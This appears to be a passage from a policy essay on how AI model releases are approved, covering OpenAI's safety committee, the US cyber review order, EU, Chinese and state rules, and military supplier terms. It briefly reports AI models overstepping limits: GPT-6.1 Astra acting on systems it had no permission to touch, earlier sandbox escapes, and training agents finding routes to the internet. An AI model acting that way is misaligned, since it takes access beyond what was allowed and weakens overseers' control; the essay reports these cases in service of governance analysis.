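Improvised safeguards can still be good, but the same people chose the standard and decided whether the model met it, at a time when they wanted to release it. A standard written a year earlier could not have been adjusted to suit the launch, though it might have fitted Astra less well.

OpenAI gave Astra a conditional approval, which allows a release only within stated limits. It began the rollout on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT customers within days. According to its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the public version refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks and similar work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.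 Most customers could use Astra for writing or ordinary programming, but OpenAI restricted the functions that had led to its Critical rating.

After a model is released under a conditional approval, somebody has to notice if customers bypass the refusals or a tester shares their access, and that person needs the authority to withdraw the model. The conditions also have to match the danger. Limiting who may use the cyber functions makes sense when the main worry is a malicious customer, but it helps much less when the worry is what the model does without being asked.

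The second decision concerned a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company dropped this plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Vetting customers would not have solved the problem, since even if a hospital gave the model a legitimate task, the model could still act on systems it had no permission to touch. OpenAI could have released it with fewer tools and permissions, but it would then have been much less useful as an agent.

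The 2025 framework did not require OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra on these grounds, because it only tracks loss of control and sets no threshold that blocks a release. The decision is therefore a sign that alignment tests now have a significant influence on releases at OpenAI. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also cost less than blocking Astra would have, because customers had received a new flagship model a few weeks earlier, and a delayed successor costs a company less than a missing product. It is unclear how OpenAI would act on the same test result if it had nothing else to sell.

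### Design choices

When Not For Private Gain appeared in September 2026, Kolter was the only member of OpenAI's nonprofit board who did not also sit on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who had joined both boards in July, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The restructuring agreements require a second director who serves only the nonprofit by late October 2026, and Christiano's appointment appears to meet that requirement. But if D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are still on the committee, three of its five members also sit on the company's board.

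Directors with seats on both boards are not bound to vote for the company's profits, and the agreements forbid them to consider profits on safety questions. But a director who has just approved a sales plan for a model may find it hard to ignore that plan when judging the model's risks. Complete outsiders would avoid this conflict but know less about the technology and the company. Christiano is a reasonable compromise, since he knows OpenAI's research from the inside and has no vote on its business. Sahoo and colleagues would go further and, for surveillance systems, give representatives of the people under surveillance as much voting power as the technical experts. This works best when a system threatens an identifiable group, and is harder to apply to a biological weapon that could kill anyone.

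Members also need evidence unfiltered by management. Under OpenAI's 2024 rules, company leaders brief the committee, but the rules also promise it regular contact with the safety teams. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

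A handful of part-time directors cannot check the work of 200 employees without help. Sahoo and colleagues describe a similar weakness in research ethics boards, some of which lack the money and expertise to spot harms. With even three or four analysts, the committee could read the raw test results, speak to dissenting advisers and hear from outside evaluators such as METR without going through management. The Hugging Face attack makes the need for analysts more obvious. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation, but it has not said whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier sandbox escapes.

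The rules should also settle what happens if the members do nothing. A contractual right of approval suggests that a release must wait for the committee, and so does Kolter's remark about models held up before a final review. But in the 2025 interview he spoke of the committee's ability to "request delays", which suggests that a release goes ahead unless the members object. The answer depends on a contract that OpenAI has not published. If a system is too dangerous to release untested, as in the earlier invented example of false clearances, the release should wait until the committee responds, because a committee that hasn't looked at the evidence knows no more than it did before the tests.

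A blocking rule makes it more tempting to override the committee when it is slow. OpenAI's agreements give the company's chief executive no right to override it. However, the nonprofit's board might be able to replace committee members, and most of its directors also sit on the company's board. A written rule against removing members for how they vote would protect the committee with little downside. Sahoo and colleagues note that US regulations already protect ethics boards from retaliation.

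Developers should be able to appeal with better evidence, since a reviewer may misread a test. Sahoo and colleagues include appeals in their proposal, along with triggers that the approval body sets out in advance. A fair appeal would go to people who did not make the original decision, and the model would stay blocked while they considered it. Employees who think a release is unsafe should also be able to appeal, so that the procedure can correct mistaken approvals as well as mistaken blocks.

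Finally, the company has to decide how much to publish. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of a rejected model's cyber skills could help attackers, and members may speak more frankly in private. But the public learned only through a rival's lawsuit that the committee had delayed any releases. OpenAI could safely publish how many models the committee reviewed each year, how many it delayed, for how long and on what general grounds. Christiano himself writes that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders can't yet judge his committee that way.

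### What the veto model assumes

Sahoo and colleagues present the veto as a basic tool of AI governance, so it matters how much of their mathematical result follows from their equations.

In their model, the share of responsibility that a chain of *n* actors can enforce, when each coordinates with the next with probability α, is

ρ = αⁿ⁻¹ / *n*

With six actors and α = 0.95, this gives

ρ = 0.95⁵ / 6 = 0.774 / 6 = 12.9%

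Most of the decline comes from dividing by six. Even if coordination never failed, ρ would be only 16.7 percent. The division describes a group that shares one responsibility, where everyone assumes that somebody else will act, rather than a group in which any member can stop the project alone. If each of six independent reviewers had a 20 percent chance of stopping a harmful project, the chance that at least one would stop it would be 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 percent. A longer chain would therefore be safer if its members held separate vetoes.

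The next equation gives the payoff to an institution that chooses a level of restraint *r* between 0 and 1, when its competitors' average restraint is *r̄*. With the default values, it is

*U* = 0.8(1 − *r*)*r̄* + 0.3*r* − 0.6*r*²

The first term is the gain from military work, the second is the reputation that restraint brings, and the third is its cost. To find the most profitable level of restraint, set the derivative with respect to *r* to zero:

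−0.8*r̄* + 0.3 − 1.2*r* = 0

In equilibrium all institutions behave alike, so *r̄* = *r*, and

*r* = 0.3 / (1.2 + 0.8) = 0.15

Sahoo and colleagues argue that careful institutions lose out to careless ones, but this equation describes a real but different problem, in which institutions take advantage of careful competitors. An institution in the equation shows more restraint when its competitors show less. Its best choice is 0.25 if they show none, and zero if their restraint reaches 0.375.

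The share of harm that the system prevents is the product of documentation *D*, enforceability ρ and restraint. For a system with a veto, Sahoo and colleagues set ρ to 1 and replace the equilibrium level of restraint with an enforced level, *R̄*, which the user of the model chooses. With perfect documentation (*D* = 1), the share of harm prevented is then *R̄*.

The table shows how much depends on these inputs. The values for *R̄* and for the imperfect veto are invented.

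| Case, with perfect documentation | ρ | Restraint | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto, six actors | 0.129 | 0.15 | 1.9% |
| No veto, three actors | 0.301 | 0.15 | 4.5% |
| Veto, *R̄* = 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 80% |
| Veto, *R̄* = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Imperfect veto, *R̄* = 0.8 | 0.504 | 0.8 | 40% |

The success of the veto is an assumption of the model rather than a finding, because the user chooses the value of *R̄*. A veto prevents 80 percent of the harm if *R̄* is 0.8, and none of it if *R̄* is 0, the default in the published code. A committee with full legal power that approves everything would then do worse than no committee at all.

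In the last row, ρ is the product of the probabilities that the veto-holder learns of the danger, decides to stop the release, and is obeyed. If those probabilities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, ρ is 0.504. Two of these steps appear to have failed at OpenAI. In India, Microsoft went ahead without clearance, so the joint board's authority did not bind the company that had the model. In the dispute over GPT-4, directors who could dismiss the chief executive could not be sure what the safety board had approved. Researchers could estimate all three probabilities from records of past reviews if companies published them.

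In the model, even the imperfect veto prevents about twenty times as much harm as documentation alone, so Sahoo and colleagues may well be right that authority matters. But the advantage is that large because documentation alone prevents very little harm and because the level of restraint is invented. Kolter's two delays are better evidence for a veto than the model, because they show people with that power using it.

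## Government review before release

In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers first, and OpenAI delayed the public launch by almost two weeks. Less than four weeks earlier, President Donald Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any power to make developers wait for permission to release a model.

### Executive Order 14409

The order responded to AI that can hack. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An early draft of the order would have made government vetting mandatory. A later draft gave officials 90 days with each model, and Trump withdrew it in May, partly because the period was so long, according to Infosecurity Magazine's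 *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. He signed a milder version on 2 June.

The final text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its third section sets out a review in five steps:

1. Several agencies build a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model".
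2. A developer that wants to take part brings in a model, which may still be under development.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides whether the model is over the threshold, after consulting other officials.
4. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
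5. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The five steps do not include approval of the public release. The order specifies a trigger, one risk dimension and a source of evidence, but it does not set a pass criterion, list the orders that officials may give or set a penalty for ignoring them. Under a separate clause, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

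Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as time before public release. The order sets no time limit on the next stage, when the partners have the model but the public doesn't. GPT-5.6 was delayed during that stage.

The review also covers only cyber skill. A model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Even if the review included biological risks, thirty days would be too short for a laboratory trial like the eight-week one with 153 novices.

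The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that a voluntary review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the time is too short to find the problem. It also warns that the government would collect sensitive details about models in one place, which would give hackers a reason to attack it. The order came with no new money, and the briefing says it is unclear what resources the agencies would have to build the benchmark.

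### A seven-page framework

The order required the agencies to work out the details within 60 days, in a framework designed with AI developers. On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed companies the next day. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting, according to people familiar with the plans cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The companies may have contributed earlier, but it is strange that they had not seen the details of a framework they were supposed to help design.

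The White House then decided to show the framework only to participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Most of what outsiders have learned since comes from a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a US non-profit, sued four parts of the government for the records on 1 September. The first response was 132 pages with almost everything blacked out (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

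The second response, on 30 October, was more informative, although the government released none of the documents. It had to supply an index of what it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. The index lists 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

- a seven-page text called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
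- a seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, which is the only record the government cites on its legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI developers, dated 25 June to 17 September, identifying the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

The government says it withheld the messages because the names in them come from confidential customer lists, which the developers had submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. This means the government told the developers which of their customers were cleared. The review therefore included end-use screening as well as the capability test. The dates show that this screening began more than a month before the framework was finished.

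It is unclear which developers the framework covers. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), Protect Democracy's page on its lawsuit, describes the framework as a review of models whose code the developers don't release. If so, it leaves out open models, whose release can't be reversed. But Protect Democracy hasn't seen the text either, and Axios' sources said officials discussed open-source models at the August briefing.

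The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Officials later told it to pause its public reports on model reviews while the agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a *Wall Street Journal* report that cited unnamed sources.

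### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone. It showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities in advance. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would start with a small group of trusted partners and had told the government who they were. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes all three statements. (The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning research organisation in Washington.)

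There is a good argument for launching such a model in stages. If it can find unknown flaws in software that hospitals and banks depend on, their security staff should be able to look for those flaws before criminals can. Anthropic had already done this with Mythos Preview, giving it to vetted partners to scan critical software. Twelve days is a short time to find and repair flaws, but it is more useful than no head start.

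The officials did not explain why twelve days was enough, or what would have happened if they had found a problem. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, complains that nobody outside the process knows when the review period began, what would have justified extending it, or what would have happened if time had run out. She says that about 100 organisations are approved and that the criteria for approval are unpublished. The public learned more about METR's inconclusive test of GPT-5.6 Sol than about the government's review of the same family of models.

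### Voluntary or a licence in practice

The administration points first to the text of the order, which doesn't require developers to submit models or penalize them for releasing one without asking. Even De Mooy, a critic, points out that an executive order cannot create a licensing regime unless Congress has already passed a law that allows it. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the administration defends the secrecy by arguing that national security tests may contain classified information, and that the government needn't broadcast everything that is unclassified. In the lawsuit, the administration claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

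Critics reply that the threat to developers comes from powers outside the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. They stayed offline for nineteen days and were still offline when OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress concludes that the administration now effectively runs a licensing system. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), a law-firm analysis, had expected something similar, because a developer that stayed out of the framework would risk harm to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny.

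The complaint also comes from outside the left. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research organisation, objects to an evaluation whose criteria, participants and reasoning the public can't see. Its analyst Juan Londoño told The Register that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. By September a coalition from both left and right wanted the framework published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

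The administration is right about the law, since OpenAI would have broken no known law by launching GPT-5.6 on 26 June. In practice, however, the delay had the main feature of a licence, because OpenAI held the model back until the government agreed to its release. The Center for American Progress goes too far in calling it "certain" that OpenAI had Anthropic's treatment in mind, since a company might also agree to a short delay because it sees the danger or wants good relations with a large customer. A developer would have to refuse such a request to test whether officials would retaliate, and none is publicly known to have done so.

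In the autumn the administration relied more on companies to police themselves. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House Accord on 29 September. They promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a review by an independent committee of the board. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), this was a move in the opposite direction from the June order. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to aim for the first board reviews by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

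None of this gives the government a say over a particular release or replaces the August framework. In mid-October, Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Jay Clayton, who heads the president's new AI task force, is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). His recommendations are due in early February 2027. Incident reports would help officials learn from events like the Hugging Face attack, but only after the harm had occurred.

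### Europe, China and the American states

Other governments have published their rules, and most either examine models after release or check for something other than dangerous capabilities.

| Design | What starts the review | What it examines | Can the government stop a release in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | A classified cyber threshold, if the developer takes part | Cyber skill; early customers | Not under the order; it can ask |
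| EU, general-purpose models | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the Commission | Systemic risks, including weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and manipulation | No approval step; it can restrict or recall a model |
| EU, high-risk systems | A listed use, such as hiring, or a regulated product | Data, accuracy, records, human oversight | For some systems, an outside body must certify first |
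| China, public generative AI | A service that could influence public opinion | Mainly the content of answers | Yes, by withholding registration |
| California, SB 53 | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations | Whether the developer publishes and follows its own framework | No |

In the European Union, the developer of a very large general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching a set threshold of training compute, or of learning that it will. The developer then assesses the risks itself and needs no approval to release the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test the model if the documents are not enough, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

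The Commission has better legal tools than the White House, because its powers come from a statute and developers can challenge its decisions in court. But a recall achieves little once people have downloaded a model's weights. The early notice helps somewhat, because the Commission can start asking questions while the model is still in training.

High-risk systems will have to pass a conformity assessment before they go on sale, but these rules do not apply yet. The provider must show that the system meets requirements on training data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, then sign a declaration and, for most listed uses, register the system. A substantial change requires a new assessment. For most listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself. Some biometric systems need assessment by an independent body. Many medical devices that contain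 AI do too, because medical device rules already require it.

This reaches harms that the company frameworks omit. A provider of hiring software would have to look for bias in its data, whatever the underlying model could do in a laboratory. But a provider that assesses its own product is in the same position as an AI company that applies its own framework, except that it faces legal penalties for a false declaration. (The whole EU law exempts systems used only for military purposes.)

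China is the only one of these governments that routinely requires official clearance before a chatbot is released to the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service capable of shaping public opinion. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. The measures exempt models that a company uses only internally, which most Western rules also leave uncovered.

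A technical standard of February 2024 sets the pass rates. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions, and no more than 5 percent of a sample of questions it should answer. The 5 percent limit stops a company from passing by making its model refuse nearly everything.

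The precision hides a flaw. Suppose that the company divides its questions equally among the 31 risks. Each risk then accounts for about 3.2 percent of the test, so a model could give an unacceptable answer to every question on three of them and still pass:

3/31 = 9.7%, which is below the permitted 10%

A pass rate for each risk would prevent this. The choice of risks is a bigger problem. Nine of the 31 risks concern discrimination, making it more prominent than in any of the company frameworks. Eight others concern what the standard calls core socialist values, and include content that might incite people to overthrow the state. None of the 31 covers how much a model would help a hacker or a weapon-maker. China's review therefore works as censorship, and shows that a government with the power to block a chatbot can use that power to control its output.

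American states rely mainly on disclosure. Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, release a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law gives no official the power to block a release, even if the developer reports that the model is dangerous.

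Lawmakers in California and New York considered going further. California's SB 1047 would have required annual audits and forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the RAISE Act in 2025, but the amended version relies on disclosure instead. New York City forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The rule sets no passing score, so an employer can keep using a tool that scores badly, though it risks a discrimination suit.

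No state official can veto OpenAI's models, but a court could forbid some of the company's conduct if it grants the injunction California is seeking in its suit over the Hugging Face attack.

### Bills that would let the government block a model

Congress could replace the informal federal system with a statute. Some bills would require tests without giving the government a veto over frontier models. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing, according to De Mooy. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require developers to evaluate certain models before deployment.

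Other proposals set conditions on the government's power to stop a model. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, if the government discloses the restriction, courts can review it and perhaps Congress can override it. The center describes the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both introduced in the summer of 2026, as early attempts to address some of these issues. De Mooy would give officials a fixed period for review, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. Officials could choose one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a short delay to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named law. They would have to explain their choice in writing, and the developer could appeal to another authority.

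Anthropic's draft bill sets a much higher bar. The government would need a court order, and would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. This standard is demanding because the risk must be imminent, not because the thresholds are especially high. Both thresholds match the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, and the casualty threshold is far below the thousands in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

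A judge might read it to mean that the harm is more likely than not. The release rule given earlier sets the limit at *B* / (*B* + *L*), which is one half only when *L*, the loss from releasing a dangerous system, equals *B*, the benefit lost by blocking a safe one. The judge would therefore be treating a catastrophe as no worse than a wrongly blocked product. In the invented example, a flagged system had a 26.9 percent chance of being dangerous, so this judge would allow the release of every system that the tests flagged. Courts can act on lower probabilities when the possible harm is grave, and a bill could tell them to. Without such an instruction, the government would often lose when its evidence was suggestive but incomplete, as most evidence from capability tests is.

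The word "imminent" also describes an attack in progress much better than a model that will give thousands of people a dangerous skill over the next year. In late May 2026, for example, an OpenAI team noticed that agents in training had found ways to reach the internet. That was a good reason to stop the runs, but a government lawyer would have struggled to show a judge that a billion dollars in damage was about to follow.

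Anthropic has an obvious interest in making releases hard to block, having lost nineteen days of sales to an order that no court had approved. That interest does not make its demand for a judge's approval unreasonable. The main drawback of requiring a court order is that the model may go on sale before the court rules. Congress could address this by combining Anthropic's idea with De Mooy's, letting an agency hold a model for up to 30 days on its own written finding and requiring a judge's approval for any longer hold. Officials could then delay a release while the evidence was fresh and uncertain, but could not block it indefinitely by doing nothing.

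### Secrecy, politics and expertise

The government needs to keep the cyber benchmark's questions and the technical findings secret. Developers who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a detailed account of how a model breaks into systems would help attackers. Neither risk explains why the public can't know how long a review may last, who can appeal or how many models the government has delayed. De Mooy points to export controls, where for decades the government published the encryption key length or computer performance that triggered a licence requirement but kept its assessment methods classified.

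The present secrecy also favours large companies. A small developer that was not at the August briefing must decide whether to take part without seeing the terms. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics worry the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Some customers also gain an advantage, because a bank on the list of trusted partners can repair its software before a bank that isn't.

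The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical misuse of such a list, in which officials give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the administration has been in conflict with a developer. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, and Anthropic sued. The danger is serious enough to justify publishing the criteria for trusted partners and the names of those that don't object, and an honest administration would lose little by doing so.

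The objection that the government lacks expertise is weaker for the cyber review than for government review in general. Rajeev Gupta, a co-founder of the insurance company Cowbell, told Infosecurity Magazine that the government "simply isn't equipped" to oversee frontier models alone. He suggested a body funded by the AI companies and backed by regulators. The NSA, however, knows a great deal about breaking into computers, probably including methods that no company knows. It is much less clearly qualified to judge whether a model is unfair to job applicants or deceives its users. A wider government review would need other agencies and more staff. Companies that paid for the reviewers might also gain influence over them.

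Against these dangers stands the fact that companies have a reason to approve their own products. A second review can also find what the first one missed. In the invented example, a test that catches only half of the dangerous systems does not justify releasing the systems that pass. Suppose that the government adds a test of its own, which also catches half, and that the two tests miss different things at random. Together they catch 75 percent. If each test wrongly flags 5 percent of safe systems, the results for 10,000 systems are:

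| | Company's test only | Both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems that pass | 100 | 50 |
| Safe systems that pass | 9,310 | about 8,845 |
| Probability that a passed system is dangerous | 1.06% | 0.56% |
| Safe systems wrongly held back | 490 | about 955 |

The second test brings the risk below the 1 percent limit but nearly doubles the number of false alarms. The benefit disappears if both tests miss the same systems, which might happen if officials only read the company's report or reran its benchmark. An outside review is therefore worth the delay only if the government has its own testers and tests, and enough access to the model to use them.

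## Military customers: supplier conditions and weapons reviews

Governments that review AI systems also buy them, and their armed forces want tools that carry out their commands. In February 2026, the US government wanted Anthropic to let the Defense Department use its models for two purposes, and Anthropic refused. Four months later, the government asked OpenAI to hold a model back.

Export controls cover sales to foreign militaries. For a country's own forces, the main checks are the supplier's terms of use and the military's weapons review, an examination of a weapon before anyone develops or fields it.

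### Google's pledge against weapons

In 2017 Google began helping the Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest the following spring, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In June 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed applications the company would not pursue. These included surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, as well as weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose was to cause or directly facilitate injury to people.

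Pichai said that Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. It was also unclear whether the pledge ruled out Maven itself. Software that labels vehicles in a video isn't built to injure anyone, but an officer may use the labels to choose a target, and the principles did not specify how direct such help had to be to be prohibited.

In October 2018, Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles.

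On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Two of its executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained the change by saying that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but does not rule out any particular use. An employee who objected to a weapons contract could previously have said that it broke the rules, but would now have to argue that the oversight was inadequate.

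Google could make the change alone because it had made the promise only to the public, whereas OpenAI made its promises about its safety committee to two attorneys general.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In later negotiations, the Pentagon wanted access to Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use them for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's exceptions left the military free to use Claude for most of its work, including intelligence analysis and planning operations.

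The talks failed in February 2026. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Officials usually worry about supply chains because an enemy might tamper with a product, but here they objected to restrictions that Anthropic had announced. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the department began removing Claude from its systems and that contractors may not use Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

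Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one unlawful. She wrote that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

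On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic had acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block functions the department considered necessary and authorised by the contract. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but ruled that the designation depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They did not dispute the conclusions of the San Francisco case, which concerned a different legal basis, so both rulings stand. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

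The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. Her distinction is a good one, because a commander can plan around a known restriction but not around a hidden flaw. But the majority worried about later changes, and the department cannot easily inspect a model to see what it will refuse next month.

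OpenAI signed its own contract to provide AI on classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. According to extracts OpenAI published, the contract permits all lawful purposes and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and involve staff with security clearances. After criticism, it announced additional wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

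The two companies' terms sound similar but differ in who sets the limit on weapons. Anthropic's exception would have applied whatever the department's policy was, whereas OpenAI's depends on that policy. OpenAI has said its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so a later change would not loosen the limit. But the policy in force, Directive 3000.09, allows autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them.

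### The argument over who decides

The government argues that Anthropic's executives are not accountable to the public because nobody elected them, whereas voters can remove a president who misuses the army and Congress can cut off the money. A supplier's restriction could also cause an operation to fail if the model refused a task halfway through. With ten suppliers, each with its own exceptions, an officer would need legal advice to know which tasks each tool may be used for.

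In a February statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions and said that the company had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the two exceptions, arguing that current models are too unreliable to choose targets without a person and that the law had not caught up with AI's use in surveillance. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

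A supplier is well placed to make the claim about reliability, since it has seen more of its model's mistakes than any customer has. The surveillance exception rests on a view about what the law ought to forbid, and Anthropic has no special knowledge of that. A company may still refuse work it thinks is wrong, as a law firm may turn away a client, but its refusal has no more authority than anyone else's moral judgment.

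The word "lawful" gives some protection against surveillance, because the Constitution and acts of Congress limit what the department may do, even if those limits are out of date. It gives much less protection against autonomous weapons, because no US statute bans them and the department writes its own rules. If the department promises to use a model only for lawful weapons, it is therefore largely promising to follow a policy that it can change.

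The government's strongest argument concerns refusals in the middle of an operation, but a contract could address those separately. Anthropic could have promised never to switch off or alter a model without notice, and the department could have agreed at the start not to use it for two purposes. The department would then have needed another supplier for those purposes, and it found one within a day. The contractor ban is harder to justify than the decision to stop buying Claude. The ban makes sense for a company that builds targeting software, but much less for one that uses Claude to check invoices on a Pentagon contract.

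Sahoo and colleagues reject both answers. In their view, militaries adopt AI through a series of ordinary choices, such as taking a military research grant, licensing a result or partnering with a defence firm, and institutions could attach a binding review to each. They want the people who live where autonomous weapons would operate to help design the rules for those weapons, and they would let these communities block research projects. Those people bear the worst of the harm, and neither a company nor a foreign electorate represents them. But no army would let the population of a country it might fight veto its weapons, so the proposal fits universities and research funders better than defence ministries.

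### What Microsoft could see in Israel

A supplier can enforce its terms only if it knows what the customer is doing. Microsoft, whose terms forbid the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, had sold software, cloud computing and AI services to Israel's defence ministry. After employee protests and press reports about the war in Gaza, it reviewed this work with an outside firm's help. On 15 May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud and AI technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms of service.

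In the same statement, Microsoft said that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies. Its review covered employee interviews and company documents.

On 6 August the *Guardian*, the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site *Local Call* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in Europe. Microsoft opened another review nine days later. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some services for one unit of the ministry and continued its other work in Israel.

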